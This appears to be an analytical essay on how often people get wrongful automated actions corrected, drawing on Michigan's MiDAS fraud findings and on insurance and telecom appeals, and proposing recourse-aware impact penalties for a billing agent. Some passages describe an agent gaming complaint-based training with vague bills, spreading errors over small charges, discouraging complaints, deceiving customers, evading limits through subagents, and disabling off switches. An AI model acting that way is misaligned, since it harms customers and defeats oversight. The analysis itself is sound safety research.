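Michigan's unemployment agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to process benefit claims, identify suspected fraud and assess penalties. According to Government Technology, MiDAS operated without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and decided cases dating back as far as 2007.

People whom Michigan accused of fraud had 30 days to contest the finding. If they didn't, the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds, as Michigan Public (2016) reported. The state's auditor general found that many people never received a notice, and that only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal.

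The agency later re-examined the findings after pressure from a member of Congress. The first review covered 22,427 of roughly 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017), and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) puts the error rate at 93%. SBAM, a Michigan business association, reports the final results in *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
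|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The agency reversed 43,928 findings in total. Presumably, all of them were still in force, because the agency would not have needed to reverse a finding that a judge had already overturned. The appeals system had failed to correct tens of thousands of wrong findings even though people who appealed usually won.

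Appeals had also revealed part of the cause. Government Technology reports that appeal judges referred to a problem with the system's data in many decisions. But a ruling for one claimant didn't correct the same mistake in other people's cases.

One common mistake was averaging wages over a quarter, which caused 72% of the reversals at that stage of the review of cases involving staff, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $500 in each week of unemployment and hid it. Anyone with a similar work history could face the same accusation, and investigating a single case well would have revealed the error.

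The reversal rates need careful interpretation because the agency was reviewing its own work. The State of Michigan also says that in most of the later review's reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. They might still have to repay those benefits, so the wrongful loss, H, would be the penalty and the other consequences of the accusation.

The cases reviewed first may not have been typical. The agency reversed 93% of that first batch. If the batch is part of the 40,195 computer-only findings, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest. Reviewing a random sample first would have given a better early estimate.

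General appeal statistics were an even poorer guide. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of all cases they heard. Applying that figure to MiDAS would have hidden how much worse its computer-only fraud findings were.

### Estimating the rate for a new action

An agent's designer often has neither appeals nor audits to work from, because the agent hasn't yet taken the action in question. The designer can still make a rough estimate in five steps:

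1. Define what makes the action wrong, what counts as a correction, and how long people have to obtain one.
2. Find existing redress systems that resemble the new one in the size of the loss, how visible it is and how much effort a complaint takes.
3. Set a low and a high value for each step in the recourse model.
4. Calculate the result with the least favourable values and again with the most favourable ones.
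5. Once the agent is in use, audit a random sample of its actions and revise the estimate.

The second step often requires more than one comparison. Medicare Advantage appeals are a poor match for phone bill disputes, because a refused treatment is hard to overlook and a doctor's office may handle the appeal. Rail compensation claims are closer in the money and effort involved, but a delay is much easier to notice than a charge. Raval's fraud data cover unnoticed charges but not complaints made only to the company. A designer might use the rail data for the complaint rate and another source for the chance of noticing. Rates from different populations don't combine exactly, so the ranges should be wider than those in any one study.

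The comparison should also involve the same kind of error. In Woodbury and Vroman's five states, 16% of refusals based on past earnings were wrong, while 0.6% of benefit payments went to people who should have failed the earnings test. Someone who used the second rate to estimate the first would have underestimated it by a factor of about 27.

### An example with ranges

Suppose a telephone company wants its agent to charge $60 to customers who haven't returned a router. The agent will wrongly charge some customers who did return theirs. A customer who objects has to phone the company and find proof of postage, which takes time worth about $10 to her.

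| Step | Low | High | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices (n) | 0.4 | 0.8 | The bill names the fee, but many customers pay automatically |
| Complains (c) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% of rail passengers who had to claim did so, and UK consumers contacted the seller about 59% of problems |
| Wins (w) | 0.5 | 0.9 | Some customers will have lost their proof |
| Share restored (r) | 0.9 | 1 | The company may keep a small late-payment fee |

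The ranges for n, w and r and the low value for c are assumptions. Multiplying the low values gives a practical reversibility of 3.6%, and the high values give 43%. The average residual loss, including the cost of complaining, is between about $39 and $59 for each wrong $60 charge.

The four values are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, so the true answer is probably in between. But the steps may well be related. A confusing bill would make customers less likely to notice the fee and less confident about disputing it. A designer who treats the steps as independent could produce too narrow a range.

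Better evidence about how many customers complain (c) would narrow the estimate more than better evidence about any other step, which suggests investigating c first. The high value for c is three times its low value, while the ratio is 2 for n, 1.8 for w and 1.1 for r.

### Updating the estimate

Suppose that, after the agent has been in use for a few months, auditors randomly choose 400 router charges whose dispute period has ended. Instead of relying on the company's file, they ask customers for proof of return and check courier records. They find 24 wrong charges, five of which the company had already refunded in full.

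The estimated correction rate is 5 ÷ 24, or 21%, but with so few wrong charges the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 42%, which is hardly narrower than the starting range. If an audit ten times as large found 240 wrong charges and 50 refunds, the interval would be roughly 16% to 26%. Precision depends mainly on how many wrong charges the auditors find, so an accurate agent needs a larger audit.

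Auditors can reduce the work by sampling suspicious charges more heavily, as long as they give those charges less weight in the calculation. They still need to check some ordinary-looking charges to estimate how many errors look normal.

The auditors should record whether the company has already refunded a charge before they contact anyone, and then make sure every wrongly charged customer gets a refund. If they made contact first, the audit would cause some of the corrections it is meant to measure. In the health audit, some insurers reversed decisions after discovering errors while preparing their files, and the inspector general's office left those reversals out of its estimate. The auditors can also ask customers without a refund whether they had noticed the charge, which would provide evidence about n and c separately.

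### Learning from complaints alone

It would be cheaper to skip the audits and let the agent learn from complaints. The agent would treat a successful complaint as evidence of a mistake and everything else as a success. But this records every uncorrected mistake as a success. If the true error rate is e and the institution corrects errors only after a complaint, the system observes

recorded error rate = e·n·c·w

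With a true error rate of 5%, the size of the mistake depends on how hard it is to complain.

| Share of errors that lead to a successful complaint | Recorded error rate | True rate compared with recorded rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 2 times as high |
| 10% | 0.5% | 10 times as high |
| 2% | 0.1% | 50 times as high |

If the company moves its complaint form to a page that few customers can find, the agent will appear to become more accurate even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Collecting more data of the same kind won't correct this error, because even a million charges would only let the company measure the recorded rate more precisely.

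The agent can also learn to make worse decisions. Suppose it can bill customers in two ways. The first produces errors in 4% of cases and describes charges clearly, so 40% of the errors lead to successful complaints. The second produces errors in 8% of cases and describes charges vaguely, so only 5% of the errors lead to successful complaints. The recorded error rates are therefore 1.6% and 0.4%. An agent trained to minimise successful complaints would choose the second method, even though it makes twice as many errors. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone, because the training favours errors that customers overlook.

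If Overman and Bayati's oversight method relied only on complaints for feedback, it would relax oversight fastest where people found it hardest to object.

In one case from the health audit, an insurer's software chose the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, so the provider appeared to be out of network and the insurer denied a $108 claim. The insurer discovered the error only after the auditors asked for the file, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. A system that learned only from complaints would have counted any of those that nobody disputed as correct denials. In Michigan, such a system would have treated people who never received a notice as confirmed cases of fraud.

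A designer could try to correct the bias by dividing the recorded error rate by an estimate of n·c·w. In the router example, that product lies between 0.04 and 0.43, so a recorded error rate of 0.5% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 12.5%. The adjustment becomes useful once an audit has narrowed the range, but the company would have to repeat the audit whenever it changed its bills or complaint process.

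Institutions find some kinds of error without complaints. An agency loses money when it overpays, so it has a reason to look for overpayments. The Labor Department's audit data on benefit payments go back to 1988, but its audits of refused claims began only in 2001.

### Differences between groups

A single correction rate can be accurate on average and badly wrong for many of the people an agent affects. Suppose the telephone company corrects 40% of wrong charges to customers who manage their accounts online and 5% of wrong charges to those who receive paper bills. If 60% of the wrong charges go to paper customers, the company corrects 19% of all wrong charges, which is nearly four times the rate for paper customers. The average must be weighted by each group's share of the wrong charges. If 80% of customers are online, weighting by share of customers instead would give 33%, which is too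 high.

Error rates can vary as much as complaint rates. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, reports that 11% of US unemployment refusals based on past earnings were wrong in 2023, compared with 26% in California and 35% in Georgia. Incorrect wage records caused 98% of these errors in Georgia but only 24% in California, so a remedy that worked in one state might do little in the other.

Error rates can also vary widely within a state. In California, the agency had rechecked some refusals without applying an alternative period for counting wages, and 90% of those refusals were wrong. In the much larger group it hadn't rechecked, fewer than 2% were wrong. The 90% figure comes from only 27 sampled cases. O'Rourke also warns against using the data to rank states, because their eligibility rules differ.

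The people most exposed to errors may also be the least likely to have them corrected. Woodbury and Vroman found that claimants whose earnings were close to the minimum for benefits were more likely to be wrongly refused because of their earnings. These claimants may also have less money and time for an appeal, though the study didn't test this. Woodbury and Vroman also found what they describe as weak evidence that race and gender affected the risk of error.

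Knowledge of the right to appeal also varies with the type of insurance. In KFF's 2023 survey, 58% of people with Medicare knew they could seek an external appeal, compared with 34% of people with Marketplace plans. A designer who used data on Medicare patients to predict how often Marketplace patients appeal would probably overestimate the rate.

Separate estimates for each group require more data than a single overall estimate. If 5% of a company's customers have paper bills, a random sample of 400 charges would include only about 20 of theirs, of which perhaps one would be wrong. Auditors can sample more charges from small groups and adjust the weights when they calculate the overall rate. Until they do, the estimate for a small group should have a wider range than the overall estimate, because one or two cases could change it a lot.

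## Building recourse into side-effect penalties and decisions to act

A designer can build an estimate of how often people get wrong actions corrected into an impact measure, or into a rule for when the agent should ask a human first. The usual impact measures can't include this estimate without changes, because they are based on what the agent could do under its best policy and what the agent itself can still achieve. The two formulas below change those assumptions. They were constructed for the billing example and are not published measures, though several papers contain something close to parts of them.

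### Predicting behaviour instead of assuming the best policy

The usual reachability formula takes a maximum over every policy the agent could follow. A behaviour-based version drops the maximum:

R_B(x; y) = E[γ^N], with everyone behaving as predicted

N is the number of steps the world takes to get from x to y, and "everyone" means the agent, the affected party and the institution that handles complaints. Grinsztajn and colleagues' φ_π,K is already a similar measure for the agent's own policy. R_B extends the idea to the people a refund depends on.

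For the wrong $200 phone charge, suppose that γ is 1 and that any successful complaint counts as reaching the uncharged state. R_B is then the chance that someone reverses the charge:

- 1, if the agent will refund the charge unprompted
- 0.5, if the customer is certain to notice and complain, because half of complaints succeed
- 0.03, if 60% of customers notice, 10% of those complain and half of those win

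The usual formula gives 1 in all three cases as long as the agent has a refund tool, because some policy would use it.

In the closest published method, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an agent should try to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The agent calculates a person's chance of reaching each possible goal, rather than guessing which goal she has. It bases this calculation on a prediction of how she and others behave. The prediction mixes habit with imperfect deliberation, so it could represent a customer who usually throws her bank statements away unopened.

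Heitzig and Potham use two separate estimates of success. The person's choices are guided by a deliberately pessimistic one, in which she expects the agent to do the worst thing it hasn't committed itself to avoiding. The other is the agent's own estimate of what will happen. Complaints need the same distinction, because a customer's guess about her chances affects whether she complains, while the reviewer determines whether she wins. In their model, an agent can also improve a person's prospects by making a binding commitment. For example, a promise to refund certain charges on request would give her a reason to ask.

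They combine the goals by raising each probability to a power greater than 1 and adding the results, so unreliable remedies count for very little. With a power of 2, which they used in their experiment, the goal of getting the $200 back contributes 1, 0.25 or 0.0009 under the three predictions.

They tested the method in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without being told her goal. The method can therefore produce helpful behaviour, but the test didn't require the person to notice a mistake or persuade anyone to correct it.

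### Measuring the affected party's loss

R_B doesn't register the size of a loss. If customers dispute $20 and $200 charges equally often and win equally often, both charges get the same score. It also leaves out the cost of complaining. The second construction measures what happens to the affected parties:

penalty = sum over j of α_j × max(U_j(do nothing) − U_j(act), 0)

U_j is the value of party j's expected situation, minus anything they spend seeking recourse. The weight α_j sets how much the agent cares about that party, and taking the maximum with zero means only losses count. If the agent does nothing, the wronged customer loses nothing. If it charges her, her expected loss is the residual loss of $196.40 from the recourse model, so the penalty is 196.40 × α.

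The designer needs to change both whose utility the formula measures and the assumption about how that person behaves. Turner and colleagues define attainable utility under the best possible policy. If the designer kept that assumption for the customer and treated her as knowing about the charge, she would always complain, and her expected loss would be $140. The loss is $56.40 higher when U reflects how customers are likely to behave.

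Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other parties' prospects to an agent's reward. When the agent finishes its task in state s, it receives an extra

α₂ × sum over V of P(V) × V(s)

Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward someone can expect from a given state onwards, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. The others follow existing policies, which may not be the best ones. A value function based on how customers really behave would already include their chances of noticing, complaining and winning.

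In one experiment, two agents had to make a box in a factory with only one key. Alamdari and colleagues varied the weight α₂ that the first agent gave to the second.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 |

With almost no weight on the second agent, the first left with the key. Returning it lost the first agent 1 point and saved the second 90, so a weight just above 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return it. Above a weight of 1, the first agent waited and let the second go first. A small weight can therefore produce precautions that lose the agent few points, while precautions that lose it more need a larger weight.

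The choice of what to count also matters. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that rewards the agent for leaving other people able to start tasks they may want to do. For example, a robot cook in a shared kitchen shouldn't use all the milk. Applied to complaints, this version would repeat the mistake of formal reversibility. A wrongly charged customer can still start a dispute, so her refund option would count as fully preserved. The paper also describes a version that multiplies each available option by its value. This would value the dispute at only $60, its average worth to her after the cost of complaining.

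### Influence over what happens next

Another approach measures how much control people have. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies a bystander who shares a space with an assistant and the user it serves. The paper's measure, empowerment, is how much information a person's actions carry about future states. The bystander's empowerment is high if different actions lead to different results, and zero if everything they do leads to the same result.

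They generated gridworlds in which an assistant could move boxes that blocked people's paths, then compared the bystander's empowerment under a trained assistant and under a reference assistant, such as one acting at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions. The rate varied with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, so crowded rooms were not the only cause.

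Yang and colleagues argue that reachability can miss this kind of harm, because a state may remain reachable only through what other people do. A refund that depends entirely on a company's goodwill is one example. But a customer's influence over the outcome can fall even as her chance of recovery rises. Suppose a customer who knows about a wrong charge complains half the time, and half of complaints succeed. Her choice then carries about 0.31 bits of information about whether she gets her money back. If the company refunds everyone automatically, the figure falls to zero, because she gets the money whatever she does. A measure of influence that considered only this dispute would score the best remedy as a loss of control. Her expected loss is the better quantity for estimating practical reversibility.

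### Whether to pay for a human check

The choice between these readings can change what an agent should do. Suppose 5% of the telephone company's $200 charges are wrong, and a human can check a charge beforehand for $8. Without the check, the expected loss per charge is 5% of the loss that remains after a wrong charge.

| Assumption about a wrong charge | Loss that remains | Expected loss per charge | Is the $8 check worthwhile? |
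|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds it unprompted | $0 | $0 | No |
| The customer always notices and complains | $140.00 | $7.00 | No |
| Customers and the company behave as predicted | $196.40 | $9.82 | Yes |

The first row assumes full restoration, meaning the agent refunds all $200 before the charge causes any other loss and the customer spends no time getting the refund. In the second row, every customer spends $30 on complaining, and the half who win get back $180. The third row keeps the same costs and success rate but uses the predicted number of complaints.

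For 100,000 charges, the checks would cost $800,000 and prevent an expected $982,000 of uncorrected losses, provided they find nearly every mistake. If they find fewer than about 81% of mistakes, they cost more than the losses they prevent. A reviewer who looks only at the faulty record behind the charge could easily find fewer.

The calculation also doesn't count the money the company wrongly keeps as a benefit. On average, the company gains $194.60 from a wrong charge and the customer loses $196.40. If the two amounts offset each other, only the $1.80 average cost of complaining would remain, and the check would almost never be worthwhile. Excluding the company's gain is a judgement about fairness, but without that judgement, taking someone's money would count as nearly harmless.

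An agent can also ask the person who gave the instruction. Heitzig and Potham find that their robot sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys, because people make mistakes and an irreversible action removes the chance to change course. In a simple version with a 10% human error rate, it asks twice. Asking helps when the person answering can recognise the mistake and cares about the outcome. An employee who approves a batch of charges may not notice a mistaken charge to an individual customer or care how it affects them.

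### Small losses spread over many people

If an impact measure treats every harm with a complaints procedure as reversible, the penalty won't stop an agent from spreading its errors over many people. Suppose a billing agent can make one wrong charge of $10,000 or 200 wrong charges of $50. The customer who loses $10,000 is certain to complain, and the chance of winning and the share of the loss restored are the same as before. Nobody disputes a $50 charge, because disputing it would cost more than the customer would get back.

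| | One charge of $10,000 | 200 charges of $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Money the company keeps | $5,500 | $10,000 |
| Customers' loss after recourse | $5,530 | $10,000 |

A penalty based only on whether refunds are possible is close to zero in either case. If its reward rises with the money collected, the agent gets more reward by making the 200 small charges.

Penalising the customers' loss reverses the order only if the penalty's weight is above about 1.01. With a weight of 1, the small charges still score $30 better, because nobody spends anything on complaining.

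The weight must be even higher to stop the agent from discouraging complaints. When a customer who would have disputed a $200 charge gives up, the company keeps another $90 on average. Her expected loss rises by only $60, because she also saves the $30 cost of complaining. The penalty outweighs the extra revenue only if the weight is above 1.5. A safer design would reward the agent for accurate bills instead of money collected, so that an undisputed mistake would earn it nothing.

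### After the agent has made a mistake

The baseline determines whether the agent has a reason to repair its mistakes. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vika (2020) gives the example of a car that has accelerated towards a red light. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the car's continued motion is part of the default at every later step, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to brake. Similarly, if the agent has made a mistaken charge, leaving it uncorrected is part of the default, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to correct it.

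Suppose the agent discovers its mistake before the customer does anything about it. A full refund would improve her expected position by $196.40. The next table shows the total penalty under different versions of the second construction, with a weight of 1.

| How the measure compares states | Agent leaves the charge | Agent refunds it |
|---|---|---|
| After each step, counting gains and losses | 196.40 | 392.80 |
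| After each step, counting only losses | 196.40 | 196.40 |
| Once, at the end of the billing period, counting only losses | 196.40 | 0 |

The first version penalises the refund as heavily as the charge, because both change the customer's position by the same amount. The second removes that penalty but still gives the agent no reason to issue the refund. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty for negative effects only. That penalty shouldn't apply to a repair, but it doesn't encourage one either.

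The third version does encourage repair. It adapts a proposal by Alamdari and colleagues to compare other people's prospects when the agent finishes with their prospects when it started, without giving credit for improvements. A billing agent may never finish, so this version makes the comparison at the end of each billing period. The designer also has to calculate each customer's loss separately. Otherwise, a discount for one customer could offset a wrong charge to another. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own version, where an agent may do harm and then just enough good to make up for it.

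Even this version can't use the customer's starting balance as its baseline. A correct bill also leaves her with less money, so the agent would have a reason to refund charges she owed. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that existing baselines either remove all incentive to undo effects or encourage some unwanted reversals. In the billing case, the agent should compare the customer's balance with what it would have been if the company had billed her correctly, which requires evidence of what she owed.

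Penalising the absolute difference is still useful for the agent's own abilities. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues with the inaction baseline, it kept agents from disabling their off switch, while penalties that counted only losses did not. A designer could therefore use two terms, one that penalises any large change in what the agent can do and another that penalises only losses to other people. Refunding $200 would barely affect the first term.

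The first term has its own weakness. Naiff and Goel explain that an agent can get around a limit on its own abilities by creating subagents, whose abilities aren't measured. The second term would be harder to avoid this way if the agent's model included the subagents' actions, because the customer loses the same $200 whichever program charges her.

### Influencing who complains

An agent can raise R_B by making complaints more common. That may be useful, for instance if it does so by writing clearer bills. But R_B also rises when people make complaints that aren't worth their time. Suppose the agent persuades everyone who notices a wrong $50 charge to dispute it. R_B rises from 0 to 0.30, but the average customer's loss also rises, from $50 to $54.50. The second construction avoids this incentive because it subtracts the cost of complaining.

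Neither construction rules out deception. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might give people false beliefs about how others behave if those beliefs helped people achieve more goals. A billing agent could tell customers that most people dispute a fee when hardly anyone does. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the difference between how people believe others will behave and what the agent predicts.

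They also warn that faulty training could produce "wishful thinking" in the agent's model of human behaviour. If a model that overestimates complaints gives the agent a lower penalty, training may favour that model over an accurate one. The designer can reduce this risk by estimating the complaint rate from audits and keeping that estimate outside the agent's control.

A behaviour-based penalty may also affect who bears the errors. It is lower for customers who are likely to complain successfully, so an agent with a choice would direct doubtful charges to them. Fewer losses would go uncorrected, but these customers would spend more time on disputes. If the agent used home addresses to predict complaints, it would also treat neighbourhoods differently. One way to prevent this is to use the predictions to decide which charges need a check, but not whom to charge.

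### Uncertain predictions

One objection is that nobody can predict complaints accurately enough to use them in a formula. Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning other people's value functions through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they don't solve the problem, and they warn that a mistaken model could make a harmful policy look beneficial.

But a decision may not need an accurate prediction. The $8 check is worthwhile if the expected residual loss from a wrong charge is above $160. With the other values unchanged, the loss is above $160 unless more than two thirds of wronged customers complain. The predicted complaint rate was 6%, so the true rate could be ten times as high without changing the decision.

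The error rate matters much more in this example. If 4% of charges are wrong instead of 5%, the expected loss falls to $7.86 and the check is no longer worthwhile. The designer would learn more from auditing a sample of charges than from studying in detail why customers stay silent.

For the $60 router charge, the estimated loss after recourse ranged from about $39 to $59. Wherever the true loss fell in that range, a $2 check would be worthwhile at any error rate above 5.1% and not worthwhile at any rate below 3.4%. A better estimate of recourse would affect the decision only between those rates.

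### Value judgements

A second objection is that these constructions require the designer to decide who counts as affected, what a customer's time is worth and when a charge is wrong, even though impact measures are supposed to limit harm without a full account of human values. Alamdari and colleagues also point out that different parties may measure their rewards on very different scales. For example, losing $200 can make one customer miss a rent payment, while another doesn't notice the loss.

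Leaving these judgements out of the formula doesn't make it neutral, because if the state includes account balances but not the customer's time, the measure gives her time no weight. Lindner and colleagues argue that current measures already need some notion of value, since not every change is harmful. Naiff and Goel give the example of an AI that discovers its actions will slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. That would be a larger impact than killing everyone on Earth if impact were measured by displaced mass.

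How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the measure. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner distinguishes between stopping an AI from seizing power and preventing ordinary side effects. He thinks the first may be possible without explicit information about what different effects mean to people, and that designers can get a long way towards the second without it but would need it to solve the problem fully. He notes that attainable utility would never register a broken vase on the other side of the planet, because the vase is too far away to affect what the agent can achieve. A wrong charge to a customer the agent will never deal with again is similar. A measure of the customer's loss needs value judgements, but it is meant to capture harms like this, which Turner's measure can miss.

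### Too much caution

Counting complaints realistically makes many routine actions look almost irreversible. If the telephone company blocked every action with an R_B below 0.80, its agent could never send a bill. Lindner and colleagues describe a related problem in environments where small actions have large effects. A strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one allows harmful side effects.

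An expected-loss calculation is less restrictive than a threshold on reversibility because it includes the error rate and the size of the harm. If only 1% of the $200 charges were wrong, the expected loss would be $1.96 and the agent could proceed without the $8 check, even though R_B would still be 0.03. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does its job effectively. The designer of a billing agent should also check the effect on customers at each stage, because it can become effective at collecting money long before it becomes accurate.

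Simplifying the agent's model of the world is another way to limit caution, but it can hide the relevant harm. Lindner and colleagues say that an agent forecasting demand for an online shop, for example, should use broad totals because modelling every customer would add irrelevant detail. That makes sense for forecasting, but in a billing system, 200 wrong charges of $50 might not be noticeable in the monthly revenue figures.

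### Counting only unprompted reversals

A simpler rule gives no credit for complaints. It counts a reversal only if the agent or its operator will find the mistake and correct it without being asked:

expected loss = e × H × (1 − q)

Here e is the share of actions that are wrong, H is the loss from a wrong one, and q is the share of wrong actions that the agent's side will fully reverse unprompted. A refund tool doesn't raise q unless someone uses it. If the telephone company can't find its own mistakes, q is zero and the expected loss is 5% of $200, or $10 per charge. The full behaviour-based calculation gives $9.82. The two methods give different answers about the $8 check only if the error rate is between 4.00% and 4.07%.

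The rule doesn't require predicting who will complain, so the agent can't lower its penalty by changing that prediction. It also removes the temptation to treat a complaints page as a safeguard. But the penalty doesn't fall when the company makes complaining easier. If everyone who noticed a wrong charge complained, the average loss would fall from $196.40 to $164, but the rule would still count $200.

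The simple rule can be expensive where recourse works well. Suppose 90% of wronged customers notice, 90% of those complain, and 90% of those get a full refund, with each complaint costing $5. The expected loss is $2.91 per charge. Under the simple rule, the company would still count it as $10, and so would pay $8 for a check that prevents less than $3 of loss.

The audits of health insurance and unemployment refusals suggest a smaller error in some real systems. Between 20% and 35% of wrong refusals had been corrected by the time of the audits. Ignoring all of those corrections would overstate the uncorrected share by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. The actual overstatement would be smaller, because institutions had found some of the mistakes themselves and the rule would count those corrections.

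The rule can also underestimate the loss when people spend more on complaining than they recover, or when H leaves out consequences such as overdraft fees. It is still a reasonable starting point for a new agent. The company can begin with no credit for complaints and add some once an audit shows that wronged customers are getting their money back.

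## Making correction depend less on complaints

A company can repair more of its agent's mistakes without being asked, and it can make recourse easier for people who still have to complain. The table lists five ways to do this, using the symbols of the recourse model: n for noticing, c for complaining, w for winning, r for the share restored and k for the burden of complaining.

| Change | What it improves | What the affected party still has to do |
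|---|---|---|
| Notice with an identifier for the action | n, c and k | Object |
| Waiting period before the action takes effect | r and k | Object in time |
| Routine checks and unprompted repair | Replaces n, c and w | Nothing, for errors the checks find |
| Automatic review of rejected appeals | w | Make the first appeal |
| Automatic compensation | Replaces c and most of w | Sometimes report the problem |

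### Notice and action identifiers

The notice for the wrong $200 phone charge could be a text message giving the amount, the reason and a reference number. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests that affected third parties may need to know only which action involved them, what authority the agent claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. Engineers and auditors need more detail, but their records should carry the same reference number.

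Rail claims show why it helps to name the responsible organisation. In the Department for Transport's 2025 survey, 22% of passengers who had to submit or confirm a claim contacted more than one organisation, and half of those had first approached the wrong train company. Having to chase the company for an answer was also common (18%).

Notices often leave out what people need. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) describes letters from Medicaid insurers that did not explain the reason for a refusal or how to appeal. The inspector general thinks poor notices may be one reason patients and their doctors appealed only 11% of refusals. In the trial of redress letters, clearer letters produced several times as many claims, which supports this view.

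### Waiting periods

A waiting period gives the affected party time to object before there is anything to undo. If the gym's booking system had held the cancellation for an hour and messaged the stranger, they could have kept their place by replying, and nobody behind them would have moved up. A customer who stops a wrong charge before the money leaves her account also avoids the overdraft fee.

The case for waiting periods is based more on reasoning than on measurement. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that a request for approval comes too late if the agent has already made the payment or sent the message. It recommends pausing before actions that are hard to reverse or that affect people other than the user. It also warns that people who have to approve everything may start approving out of habit. The paper doesn't measure how many wrong actions a pause would prevent.

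A pause prevents few wrong charges if customers stay silent. If only 6% of wrongly charged customers object, as in the original billing example, at least 94% of the wrong charges still go ahead. The company also has to delay every correct charge. Suppose 5% of charges are wrong and customers stop a quarter of those during a one-week pause. The pause saves at most $2.50 per charge (5% × 25% × $200), so it isn't worthwhile if a week's delay costs more than that. Delay does more harm when the action helps someone. Holding every benefit payment for a week would leave claimants short of money even though most payments were correct.

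### Routine checks and unprompted repair

Openreach, which runs the network that most British phone and broadband companies use, has checked for errors beyond the cases raised with it. It notifies those companies when a late repair entitles a customer to compensation. Ofcom's *Improving compensation for landline and broadband customers* (2020) reports that one company asked about customers who had requested compensation but for whom it had received no notification. Openreach had wrongly classed their repairs as exempt. It then reviewed all of that company's exempt repairs over six months and found 3,226 that qualified for compensation.

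Openreach retrained its staff and added a manual check. Wrong exemptions fell from over 18% of the cases it reviewed in October 2019 to under 1% by March 2020. Complaints from some customers had led to a search that also covered people who never complained.

Some customers got nothing back even though Openreach had found the errors. Openreach compensated the phone companies in July 2020, but one of them said it would give the money to charity because it could not identify the customers it owed. A record linking each repair to a customer would have prevented this.

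Regularly reviewing a sample of decisions can find errors that no one has complained about. Of the 37 states the inspector general surveyed, 13 regularly reviewed samples of Medicaid insurers' refusals, and several found that insurers had refused necessary care. One state official reported that unqualified staff had made final decisions without a medical director's review. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that remedies should correct both the outcome and the rule behind it. For a billing agent, that would mean fixing the faulty rule and finding and refunding every charge made under it.

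### Automatic review in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage insurers automatically send every appeal they reject to an independent reviewer. In 2019, these insurers fully or partly reversed 82% of the refusals that people appealed. Medicaid managed care has no automatic outside review, and its insurers reversed 36%.

The HHS Office of Inspector General suggests that a "sentinel effect" may help explain the difference. An insurer has a reason to review appeals carefully if an outsider will see every one it rejects. The independent reviewer reversed only 9% of the cases it received, which is consistent with careful reviews by the insurers.

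Several other explanations are also plausible:

- **Weaker first decisions.** RISE's *OIG puts new numbers on Medicare Advantage prior authorization* reports that insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities. RISE, which runs health insurance conferences, sees this as a sign of weak initial reviews. According to AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, the inspector general has asked the government to address any breakdown in those reviews.
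- **Missing documents.** Doctors may leave documents out of the first request more often in one programme than in the other.
- **Government audits.** Federal officials check a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals every year, while most of the surveyed states did not regularly check Medicaid refusals. These audits could make insurers more careful even without the independent reviewer.
- **Different cases.** People appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2019, compared with 11% in Medicaid. The smaller group may have had stronger cases, and the two programmes also cover different patients.

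Differences between companies also suggest that automatic review is only part of the explanation. According to KFF, UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed refusals in 2025 in Medicaid, where outside review isn't automatic. That is about twice Kaiser Permanente's rate in Medicare Advantage, where outside review is automatic.

Automatic review can also reverse a larger share of refusals than optional review, even without the sentinel effect. In the 14 states that offered Medicaid patients an optional external medical review, reviewers reversed 46% of the refusals they examined. But people requested a review of only 5% of the refusals that insurers had upheld, so reviewers reversed about 2% of upheld refusals. The automatic reviewer in Medicare Advantage reversed 9%, about four times that share, even though it reversed a much lower percentage of the cases it examined.

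The independent reviewer still sees a case only after someone makes the first appeal, and most refusals are never appealed. The inspector general recommended automatic outside review for Medicaid too, but the federal agency responsible did not say whether it agreed. If some states introduced automatic review before others, researchers could compare them and get better evidence of a sentinel effect.

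### Automatic compensation for telecoms faults

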